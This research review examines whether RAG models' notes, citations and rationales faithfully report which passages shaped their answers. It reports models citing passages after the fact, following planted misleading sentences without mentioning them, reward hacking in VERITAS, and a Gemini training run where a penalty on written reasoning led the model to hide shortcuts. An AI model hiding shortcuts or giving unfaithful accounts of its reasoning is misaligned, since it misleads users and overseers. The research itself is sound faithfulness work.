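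A different problem arises when a note replaces the passages, as in DeepNote. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), Li, Hua and colleagues had one model condense the passages and another answer from the condensed text alone. Deleting the correct answer from that text lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than deleting an unrelated phrase of the same length. The second deletion is a useful control for the damage any edit does. But the answering model had no other text to use, so a large loss was almost inevitable. In Chain-of-Note, the model could still draw on the passages after the note was edited.

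### What follows for notes, rationales and tokens

No published study appears to have directly edited Chain-of-Note's notes, InstructRAG's rationales or Self-RAG's reflection tokens. The evidence comes from other kinds of written reasoning, produced by models that were trained differently.

It does suggest that a false conclusion in a note or rationale would often carry over into the answer. Both methods place the judgment after the passages and immediately before the answer, the order in which models most often followed a contradictory trace. If the notes ended by favouring 1899, a small model might well answer "1899" even though the passage giving 1889 was still in its input. The notes would then affect the answer without necessarily improving it, since the model would also be following its own mistakes.

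The evidence is weaker for verdicts on individual passages, which the filtering view depends on. AVeriTeC is the closest comparison, because the model judges the evidence point by point before reaching a verdict. Outputs matched the edited judgments only 55% of the time, even though there were only two possible verdicts. A model might likewise ignore a note that calls the 1889 passage irrelevant if the notes do not also state a conclusion.

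A direct test would stop Chain-of-Note's output after the last note, before the concluding sentence, and change the verdict in a note while keeping the dates. Replacing "The first passage gives 1889" with "The first passage is irrelevant" changes the verdict but also deletes the answer. A better edit would be "The first passage gives 1889, but for a different tower", with a paraphrase that keeps the original verdict as the control. InstructRAG's rationales are harder to edit because Wei and colleagues designed them to include the answer, which may appear several times.

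For Self-RAG, researchers could change the "relevant" token to "irrelevant" before the model writes its sentence, keep the passage the same, and see whether the sentence changes. This would test whether reading the token affects what the model writes, since the token is already certain to affect the score.

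## Do written judgments report the passages that the model used?

Editing a judgment can show whether the answer depends on the judgment's text, but not whether the judgment is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports which passages influenced the answer. Most of the evidence on faithfulness concerns citations, markers such as "[1]" that link a sentence to a passage. A citation is a very short written judgment that the passage is the source of the sentence.

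### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the passage supports the sentence, whatever the model did with the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful one:

1. The cited passage is among those the system retrieved.
2. The passage supports the statement.
3. The passage causally influenced the statement.

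The table applies these conditions to the Eiffel Tower example.

| Answer | Passage cited | Actual source of the year | Retrieved? | Supports the answer? | Influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 passage | 1889 passage | yes | yes | yes |
| 1889 | 1889 passage | parametric knowledge | yes | yes | no |
| 1889 | height passage | 1889 passage | yes | no | no |
| 1889 | a guidebook the retriever did not return | parametric knowledge | no | perhaps | no |
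| 1899 | 1899 passage | 1899 passage | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first and last rows meet all three conditions, and the answer in the last row is false. A reader cannot tell the first two rows apart. Wallat and colleagues call the second row post-rationalisation, meaning a judgment made after the fact and presented as a citation.

The definition applies to one citation at a time, so it does not cover omissions. A model could faithfully cite the 1889 passage and leave out another passage that also influenced it. A reading note can have the same fault if it dismisses a passage that affected the answer.

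Self-RAG avoids part of the problem by basing each candidate sentence on a single passage. The sentence cannot come from the other passages retrieved at that step, but it can still come from the model's parametric knowledge.

The output alone doesn't show whether a passage influenced the answer, so Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. The first test alters the relevant information in the cited passage. If the 1889 passage now gives 1887, the model should change its answer or get the year from somewhere else. A model that still answers "1889" and cites the altered passage fails. The second test adds irrelevant text, which should leave the citations unchanged as long as the answer stays the same.

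### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text. The model predicts which passages are relevant, chooses which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. Its judgments therefore come before the answer, as they do in Chain-of-Note.

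The researchers used questions from Natural Questions, with five passages each. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase alone gives no information about the question, so a model that cites only its real sources should ignore it.

| Passage that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
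|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The phrase seldom led the model to cite a random passage but often led it to cite one on a related subject. Judging relevance and choosing citations in advance did not prevent this.

The experiment is limited to one model, in a compressed version, and one set of questions. Changing the input also changed some answers, and the original phrase reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. The 12% figure, for example, is 116 of 936 cases, although the researchers had prepared 1,344. They also did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the phrase. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it may have cited the altered passage in addition to the correct one rather than in place of it.

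Wallat and colleagues infer from this result that the model had an answer in mind and then looked for a passage to match, but it could also have read the answer in the right passage and still chosen its citations by matching words. The citation would be unreliable in both cases, but only the first involves a prior belief. The 57% is how often a passage altered to attract a citation did so, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

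*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added the missing control. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

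The table shows how often the model cited the altered passage for the sentence in question, in percentage points above the control. QAMPARI and HAGRID are question sets based on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages.

| Test set | Retrieved but uncited passage | Random passage | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
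| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The control mattered most for the last column, which counts any citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer. The rate was 79–90% with the planted words. Without them it was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the model already cited, so the high raw rate came entirely from that selection.

The rates for uncited passages are far below the 57% for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including answers that no longer contained the planted words. Excluding those answers would raise the rates, but probably not to anywhere near 57%. The models, citation rules and planted phrases also differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

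Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following the prompt when it cited the altered passage. The prompt told it to answer from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words. This explanation is more plausible for some phrases than for others. Adding "opened in 1889" to the height passage would give that passage the answer, so citing it would be reasonable. But "Heath Ledger plays the" tells a reader almost nothing about *The Dark Knight*. The researchers did not check by hand how many cases were of each kind.

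Even layout can affect citations. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), formatting a passage as a list, without changing its words or their order, raised its estimated citation rate by 6.7 points. The list supports an answer no better than the original paragraph, but it may be easier for the model to use, so the extra citations could still be faithful.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied which internal activations cause Llama-3.1-8B to cite a document. They gave the model a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones made a citation more likely. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to detect that the question and the document mention the same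 thing. The activations at the answer had less effect than the researchers had expected.

They then amplified the components involved by 20%. The model then produced more than 90% of the citations that it had wrongly left out, and the correctness of its answers hardly changed. Citing and answering may therefore be partly separate processes. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. They also found the components in one small model that had a single document to read.

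### Removing passages one at a time

A more direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it and see what changes. Jain and Vedam (*CUE-R*, 2026) gave models five passages and asked for an answer, a list of the passages used, a confidence level and a brief rationale. They then removed one passage, replaced it with an unhelpful one, or added a second copy of it. Where possible, they picked a passage that the model had reported using and the test set marks as supporting evidence.

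The table gives results on 200 HotpotQA questions for Qwen3-8B and 100 for GPT-5.2. The "trace" is what the model reported about its answer.

| Model | Change to the passage | Correct answers | Reported passages that were supporting evidence | Change in trace (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 58.5% | 82.3% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | removed | 28.5% | 39.2% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | replaced | 27.0% | 35.3% | 0.64 |
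| Qwen3-8B | duplicated | 58.5% | 84.5% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 69.0% | 87.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | removed | 48.0% | 57.5% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | replaced | 49.0% | 53.3% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | duplicated | 67.0% | 88.0% | 0.08 |

The fall in accuracy suggests that the models often needed the passages they reported using. But Jain and Vedam did not remove unreported passages for comparison. They also preferred to remove passages known to contain supporting evidence, and losing one of those would lower most models' accuracy whatever they had reported.

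The change in the trace is less informative than it looks. With E and E′ for the sets of reported passages before and after the change, and c and c′ for the confidence levels, it is

D = 0.5 · (1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|) + 0.3 · [answer changed] + 0.2 · |c − c′|

The middle bracket is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model first reports only the 1889 passage and, after that passage is removed, reports only the height passage. The first term is then at its maximum of 0.5, even if the answer and the confidence stay the same. The report had to change because the model could not report a passage it no longer had.

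Removing one passage at a time can also miss real influence. In a further test on 51 questions for which the model had at least two supporting passages, Jain and Vedam found that removing one of two lowered the F1 score by about 0.2 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. In 13.7% of cases, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did. A test that removed only one passage at a time would wrongly classify both citations in these cases as unfaithful.

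Parametric knowledge can hide a passage's influence in the same way. A model that takes the year from the 1889 passage may still answer "1889" after the passage is removed, because it also learned the date in training. Changing the date in the passage is a better test, since the passage and the model's parametric knowledge then lead to different answers.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compare citations with measured influence directly. Their score for each passage is

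φ = 0.8 · Δa + 0.2 · Δc

where Δa is the change in the words of the answer when the passage is removed, and Δc is the change in the set of citations. A passage counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, subject to a minimum. About half of the passages therefore count as influential by design, so the number of influential but uncited passages cannot be taken at face value.

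The main run tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. Its citations matched the test set's supporting articles with a score of 71.55%, and 53.53% of its answers were correct. These figures measure correctness but not whether the model used the passages it cited (faithfulness), because the researchers switched off the influence measurement to save computation.

They report influence for only one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right two articles. The ten passages it received fell into four groups.

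| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

The cited passage in the right-hand column, which Faizan and Alharthi call a "hallucinated citation", had a low influence score only by comparison with the other passages. The mean score was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is the average over the ten passages, even the lowest score was at least about 0.65. Removing almost any passage seems to have changed most of the output's wording, so the score may reflect rewording more than influence on the answer.

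### Influences that the response leaves out

Checking citations cannot reveal an influence that the model never mentions, but researchers can study such omissions by planting the influence themselves. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a sentence favouring a wrong answer to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions, after the options. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct.

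They tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-5.4. For a subset of 1,153 questions, another model checked whether each response mentioned the planted sentence. Its labels closely matched those a person gave to a sample. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Planted sentence | R1-14B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong option | Fabricated evidence | 63 | 43 | 21 |
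| Chose the suggested wrong option | Bare assertion | 73 | 62 | 49 |
| Did not mention the sentence | Fabricated evidence | 10 | 54 | 52 |
| Did not mention the sentence | Bare assertion | 73 | 93 | 87 |
| Chose the wrong option, among responses that did not mention it | Fabricated evidence | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Chose the wrong option, among responses that did not mention it | Bare assertion | 88 | 72 | 61 |

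Multiplying the last two measures gives the share of all responses that adopted the suggestion without mentioning it. For the three models, this share was 64%, 67% and 53% with bare assertions, but only about 1%, 8% and 1% with fabricated evidence. A few of these responses would have been wrong even without the planted sentence, but the models rarely chose the suggested options when it was absent.

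Fabricated evidence resembles the 1899 passage more than a bare assertion does, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to retrieval. However, a response counted as mentioning the evidence if it repeated the false claim, so a model that wrote "the tower opened in 1899" without naming its source would pass.

A bare assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option by 71 points when it appeared to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it appeared to come from a patient. A rationale that discussed only the medical facts would leave out the influence of the apparent source.

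The two open models mentioned the planted sentence much more often in the reasoning they wrote before responding, and left it out in only 2–19% of cases. (OpenAI does not show GPT-5.4's full reasoning.) A small model that read GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. When it read only the final responses, it caught at most 32% for any of the three models. These results were obtained with guidance that Linzmayer and Elhadad had developed on the same data, so they may be too optimistic.

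Reading notes come before the answer, like this reasoning, but the model writes them for a reader, like the response. The medical results therefore do not show how often notes would leave out an influence. The planted text was also a single sentence in a fixed place in the question, whereas a Chain-of-Note model receives several retrieved passages and has to comment on each.

### Right label, wrong excerpt

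A model may correctly call a text relevant but point to the wrong part of it. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested this with two collections of Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted the text relevant to each of 120 queries. Models first labelled whole articles as relevant or not. In a separate request, they had to extract the relevant text from articles that people had judged relevant.

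The table gives percentages for the 2009 collection. The irrelevant articles are ones that search systems had ranked highly.

| Model | Relevant articles labelled relevant | Irrelevant articles labelled irrelevant | Extracted text that people had highlighted | Highlighted text that the model extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4 | 30.1 | 52.3 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.0 | 77.6 | 57.8 | 80.9 |

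Llama recognised most relevant articles largely because it called most articles relevant. When it extracted text, it copied more than half of the article in about 81% of cases, which made it easy to include the relevant part. Both models did worse when the relevant text was spread over several places.

These results show whether the models could find the right reasons, but they do not show whether those reasons produced the labels. The label and the excerpt came from separate requests, so the excerpt could not have influenced the label. RAG systems also usually retrieve short passages, which contain less irrelevant text to copy. Still, a note or rationale can quote the part of the passage it is about, while a label such as Self-RAG's relevance token does not show which part that is.

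A model can also list the right evidence and then give a verdict that does not fit it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, their own lists often had items on both sides.

### When a supporting quotation is enough

Defenders of written judgments can reply that most readers want to know whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it. If a rationale quotes the 1889 passage and the reader can confirm the quotation, it matters little whether the model took the date from the passage or remembered it.

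*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) deliberately looks for evidence that is relevant to the question, rather than evidence that influenced the model. It studies classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed options and write no text. Its method ranks the sentences of a document by how much attention the classifier gives them. In 20 of 24 models, the top-ranked sentence matched evidence marked by people more often than the top choice of a method that removes sentences one by one. The removal method did worse when a document repeated its evidence or when the model could answer without it. The attention method could also find good evidence when the classifier's answer was wrong, so it can help a reader correct the model.

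A quotation is enough when the answer is a fact that the passage states, the source is reliable, and the reader checks the quotation. A bare citation marker is less useful. Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader who follows the citation to the Batman cartoon will find the answer's words there and feel reassured. If the model had to quote the supporting sentence in full, the reader would see that the sentence does not mention the film.

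When the model has to choose between conflicting passages, the reader needs to see the contrary evidence, whether or not it influenced the model. A rationale can quote the 1899 passage accurately and leave out the 1889 passage, and a reader who checked only the quotation would have no reason to doubt the answer.

Faithfulness itself matters when the answer depends on judgment, such as which treatment to recommend. Every medical fact in a response may be accurate even though a suggestion the response doesn't mention decided the choice. Faithfulness also matters to the people who maintain a system. When a publisher corrects an article, the maintainers need to know which earlier answers depended on it, and unfaithful citations would lead them to check the wrong ones. If a model quotes current passages but answers from memory, its quotations will appear to support its answers until a fact changes.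 The model may then give the old answer and cite the new article.

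## Does rewarding the written judgment make it more faithful?

Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG train a model to imitate example judgments. Some newer systems instead use reinforcement learning and reward the model for both its written judgment and its answer. Whether this makes the judgment more faithful depends on what the reward measures.

### How search agents reason between searches

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search and what to search for. In Search-R1, a standard example, the model writes some reasoning and then a search query. The software adds the retrieved passages to the text, and the model reasons again before it searches further or answers. The reasoning after each search serves as a kind of reading note, because the model can use it to work out which passages help.

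Search-R1's basic reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. As with any answer-only reward, the reasoning affects the score only by changing how often the answer is right.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) assessed the reasoning this produces. They checked whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses and is consistent with the retrieved text, and whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a string search checked the third. The table compares two 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1, one of which was also rewarded for correctly formatted output. All figures are percentages.

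| Test set | Reward | Exact match | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning consistent with retrieved text | Answer appears in last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answer | 48.0 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Natural Questions | Answer and format | 48.8 | 90.6 | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| HotpotQA | Answer | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| HotpotQA | Answer and format | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |

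The two versions are about equally accurate, but the one with the format reward scores far lower on the last two measures. This seems to be mainly because it left reasoning out, not because it reasoned falsely. Zhou and colleagues read its outputs and found that after a search it often just restated what it needed to find out and searched again, without discussing the passages. It tended to repeat this until it ran out of searches and had to answer.

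This result supports the other-causes view, since a model that wrote little about its passages answered as well as one that wrote more. The first version's reasoning may still have helped it, because the two versions were trained differently and may have learned to answer in different ways.

### EviNote-RAG: rewarding notes that entail the answer

*EviNote-RAG* builds on Search-R1 by letting the model write a note after each search, in which it marks key and uncertain information. A small judge model with 144 million parameters reads the last note and a claim such as "1889 is the answer to 'When did the Eiffel Tower open?'" It estimates the probability, E, that the note entails the claim, meaning that the claim follows from the note. The reward is:

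- 1 + E if the answer is correct and the output has the required format;
- 0.1 + E if the answer is wrong but the format is right and the note has the required marks;
- 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the entailment reward. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over seven test sets.

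| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 40.7 |
| With optional plain summaries | 45.9 |
| With marked notes | 46.7 |
| With marked notes and the entailment reward | 48.3 |

The entailment reward contributed only 1.6 of the 7.6 points. Much of that came from Bamboogle, where the 7.2-point gain amounts to nine of 125 questions. On the other six sets the average gain was 0.7 points, and on PopQA the reward lowered the score by 3.4. Part of the notes' own advantage may come from steadier training, because in these experiments Search-R1's training broke down partway through.

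The reward doesn't depend on whether the note came from the passages. The judge model reads only the note and the claim, so a model that writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" from memory can earn the full entailment reward even if no passage contains the date.

The reward also doesn't measure whether the answer follows from the note, because the claim contains the reference answer rather than the model's own. A model that writes a note entailing 1889 and then answers "1899" can receive up to 1.1, while a correct answer after a note that doesn't entail it may receive only 1. For any given note, a correct answer still receives 0.9 more than a wrong one, which encourages the model to use a good note. But the rise in E during training shows only that the notes supported the correct answer more strongly, not that the model relied on them.

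### Rewarding evidence that is enough by itself

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reward a model for extracting evidence that is sufficient to answer the question. Their system, EviOmni, reasons about the passages and then writes a short extract. During training it answers each question three times, and the answer reward is the average score of the three answers:

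R = (F(o₁) + F(o₂) + F(o₃)) / 3

F is the F1 score for word overlap with the reference answer. The model writes o₁ from the question, passages and reasoning, o₂ from the question and extract alone, and o₃ from all of these. Smaller rewards encourage correct formatting, thorough reasoning and an extract much shorter than the passages.

For o₂, the software deletes the passages and the reasoning from the input and runs the model again from the start. Blocking the model's attention to that text wouldn't be enough, because the internal representation of the extract may already hold information from the passages. An extract giving the tower's opening year would get a high reward, while one giving only its height would get a low reward unless the model already knew the year.

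This comes closer to a causal test than EviNote-RAG does, because the passages can influence o₂ only through the extract. But the reward doesn't compare the extract with the passages, so the model could write a date from memory in the extract and then answer from it.

The main benefit was shorter input, as the extracts were 16 to 18 times shorter than the full passages. With the 7-billion-parameter model, answering from the extracts scored 47.0% on Natural Questions, compared with 48.8% from the full passages. The corresponding scores were 64.8% and 65.3% on TriviaQA, and 28.0% and 25.8% on HotpotQA. A version that reasoned before extracting but had no such training scored 0.8 to 2.5 points lower than EviOmni.

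Testing the extract alone made little difference to accuracy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding only o₃ gave an average accuracy of 38.6% on the three sets, rewarding only o₂ gave 39.1%, and rewarding all three answers gave 39.5%. Adding as many as eight irrelevant passages also did little harm, but Zhao and colleagues chose them at random, and random passages are usually easy to dismiss.

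A preliminary experiment somewhat supports the filtering view. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one small model to reason before extracting and another to extract immediately. When the passages contained the answer, the model that reasoned first kept it in 75.2% of its extracts on Natural Questions, compared with 70.8% for the other model. On HotpotQA the figures were 67.7% and 60.6%. Writing about the passages first apparently helped the model choose what to keep.

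### VERITAS: rewarding each link

In VERITAS, Zhou and colleagues turned their three measurements into rewards:

R = w₁ · answer + w₂ · evidence + w₃ · query + w₄ · conclusion

The first term (weight 1) rewards a correct answer, the second (0.05) reasoning consistent with the retrieved text, the third (0) a query that follows from the reasoning, and the fourth (0.02) an answer that appears in the last piece of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues dropped the query term because existing agents already did well on it.

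Using Claude to grade every output during training was too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments of the evidence link. One researcher labelled 100 examples by hand, and the grading model's judgments matched 91 of the labels.

The table gives averages over seven test sets, in percent. The grading model produced the consistency scores, so they differ somewhat from Claude's.

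| Version | Exact match | Reasoning consistent with retrieved text | Answer appears in last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| VERITAS, evidence reward | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| VERITAS, conclusion reward | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| VERITAS, both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| VERITAS, evidence reward from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 | – |

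The evidence reward raised consistency by 8.9 points and exact match by 1.6. Three further runs with this reward had exact match scores between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the accuracy gain is small but fairly stable. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers.

The results on the separate test sets give little support to that conclusion. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but exact match rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose by 4.2 points, while consistency rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. The reward may have improved the answers in some other way, for instance by changing how the agent searched.

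The model that graded the reasoning in these tests had also supplied the training reward, so if the agent learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, its score would rise without any real improvement. Zhou and colleagues report using an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare existing agents, but they did not use it for the VERITAS results in the table.

In most runs, they introduced the new rewards only after the first pass through the training data. When they rewarded consistency from the start, consistency reached 76.6%, the highest figure in the table, but exact match was 1.4 points lower than with the delayed reward. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing the task better. Raising the weight on either new reward above 0.05 also harmed accuracy.

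### The objection: agreement is not influence

EviNote-RAG and VERITAS measure whether texts agree, but a judgment is faithful only if it states what influenced the answer. A model that answers from memory can write "The first passage gives 1889", answer "1889", and earn the same reward as one that took the date from the passage.

More training of the same kind may not help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, point out that if each training question comes with only one document, a model that uses the document and one that ignores it may behave identically on every example. Training then can't favour the model that uses the document.

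An agreement reward could even favour a less faithful note. A model that answers from memory might write "I already knew that the tower opened in 1889." The VERITAS judge could mark this sentence down because it checks for claims that the retrieved text doesn't support. It would be less likely to mark down a note that attributes the date to the 1889 passage, even though the model answered from memory.

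### Better answers that depend less on the evidence

Xu and colleagues tested whether training can improve answers while making them less dependent on the evidence. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes a response and is trained to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a larger "teacher" model. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the questions came from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers on language processing.

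For each test question, the researchers edited the paper so that it supported a different answer. They also made a version without the evidence needed to answer, where the correct response was to decline. The table gives percentages, and its fourth column includes only the questions that each model had answered correctly from the original paper.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept the old answer after the edit | Declined when the evidence was missing | Claims supported by the paper |
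|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning and answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |

Models that did better on the original papers did worse on every other measure. Distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points, but the student became much more likely to keep its old answer when the paper no longer supported it. This increase was about 20 points for the quarter of questions where the untrained student most favoured the original answer, and about 5 points for the quarter where it favoured that answer least. Training seems to have made the student rely more on answers it already preferred.

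The third row is the closest to Chain-of-Note, which also trains a small model to imitate a stronger one's writing. Training on the teacher's reasoning made the student more likely to ignore the edit than training on answers alone did. This is some evidence against the idea that writing out reasoning makes the answer depend on the evidence, although the reasoning was not a set of notes on separate passages.

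None of these training methods rewarded a judgment for agreeing with the evidence, so the experiment is only a partial test of the objection. In distillation, the student learns to write what a good reader of the paper would write. VERITAS is stricter in one respect, because its judge compares the reasoning with the retrieved text. But neither method checks whether the answer would change if the text did. The main VERITAS and EviNote-RAG results include no edited passages, so a similar loss could have gone undetected even though accuracy rose.

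### A penalty on written reasoning

A model can also respond to pressure on its reasoning by hiding what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about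 as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

Unlike the Gemini model, which could avoid the penalty by leaving something out, a model in VERITAS has to write a note that fits the passages. Leaving out the discussion, as the version of Search-R1 with the format reward often did, would score badly. The new rewards in VERITAS also have small weights. The two cases are most alike when a model answers from memory, because saying so could reduce its reward. Google's result makes it plausible that a model would learn to stop saying so, but doesn't show how often this would happen with notes.

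### The reply of those who reward judgments

Zhou and colleagues argue that readers need the intermediate reasoning to see how an agent broke a question down and found its evidence. Reasoning that ignores or contradicts the retrieved text doesn't help them do this, however the agent reached its answer. By this argument, agreement between the reasoning and the retrieved text is worth rewarding for its own sake, especially if accuracy does not suffer.

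A model that learns to write more accurate notes may also give better answers by following them, even though the reward doesn't require it to follow them. Li, Shi and Li found that models often followed a written conclusion placed just before the answer.

These are good reasons to reward agreement, but they do not show that a rewarded note correctly reports which passages influenced the answer.

### A reward based on changing the passages

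To reward faithfulness more directly, researchers could edit the passages during training and see which edits change the answer. Let uᵢ be 1 if the model's note names passage i as a source of the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let cᵢ be 1 if the answer changes when passage i is edited and 0 if it stays the same. With k passages, the reward could be

R = (1/k) · Σᵢ [uᵢ = cᵢ]

where the bracket is 1 if the two values match and 0 otherwise. In the Eiffel Tower example, one edit would change the year in the 1889 passage to 1887, and the others would change the height and the year in the other two passages. The table assumes that only the first edit ever changes the answer.

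| Actual source of "1889" | Source named in the note | Does the first edit change the answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 passage | 1889 passage | yes | 1 |
| Memory | 1889 passage | no | 2/3 |
| Memory | memory | no | 1 |
| 1889 passage | memory | yes | 2/3 |

An agreement reward could give the second row full marks and the third row a lower score. The new reward favours the faithful note in both cases. It would have to be combined with a reward for correct answers, because otherwise the model could earn it by ignoring every passage and accurately reporting that it had.

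Such a reward would take a lot of compute, since each output would need k further answers. It would also be wrong in some cases where two passages give the same date, the problem that Jain and Vedam found when they removed passages one at a time. Editing passages in groups would help, but would take even more compute.

No published study appears to have rewarded notes in this way. The nearest attempt is Xu and colleagues' own remedy, which trains the student on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question. It adds a penalty to ordinary distillation:

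L = max(0, m − s(a₀ | D₀) + s(a₁ | D₀)) + max(0, m − s(a₁ | D₁) + s(a₀ | D₁))

D₀ and D₁ are the two documents, each given with the question, and a₀ and a₁ are the answers they support. The score s is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The penalty is zero only if, with each document, the answer it supports scores at least m higher than the other answer. The researchers set m to 0.2. If D₀ gives 1889 and D₁ gives 1887, the model must prefer 1889 with D₀ and 1887 with D₁, which it cannot do if it ignores the documents.

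On QASPER, this method kept most of the gain in accuracy, answering 51.9% of questions correctly on the original papers. Accuracy on the edited papers rose from 39.2% under ordinary distillation to 42.7%, and the student declined to answer in 19.1% of cases where the evidence was missing, up from 14.4%. Training on paired documents without the penalty or any other added answer objective gave only 38.5% on the edited papers, so exposure to the edits was not enough to improve accuracy on them. Even with the penalty, the student responded less to the evidence than it had before any training.

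Xu and colleagues got better results by showing the teacher, but not the student, which part of the paper determined the answer. Accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and the share of cases in which the student kept its old answer fell to 14.8%. All three figures are better than the untrained student's. But someone has to mark the decisive evidence for every training question.

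Neither method is designed to make a written judgment more faithful. The penalty compares answers scored right after the document and question, with no reasoning in between, so a model could learn to follow the document and still name the wrong passage in its note. *SCOTT* addresses the link between the judgment and the answer by training on altered rationales paired with the answers they support. The reward described above would also test whether the note correctly reports each passage's effect.

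Training a model to follow edited documents is also risky. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that follows its evidence more closely may still give false answers if the evidence is false. A model that learns to answer "1887" whenever a passage gives that year may also be more easily misled by the 1899 passage. The reward for matching notes to edits would not itself encourage this, because it depends on whether the model correctly reports a passage's influence, not on whether it follows the passage.
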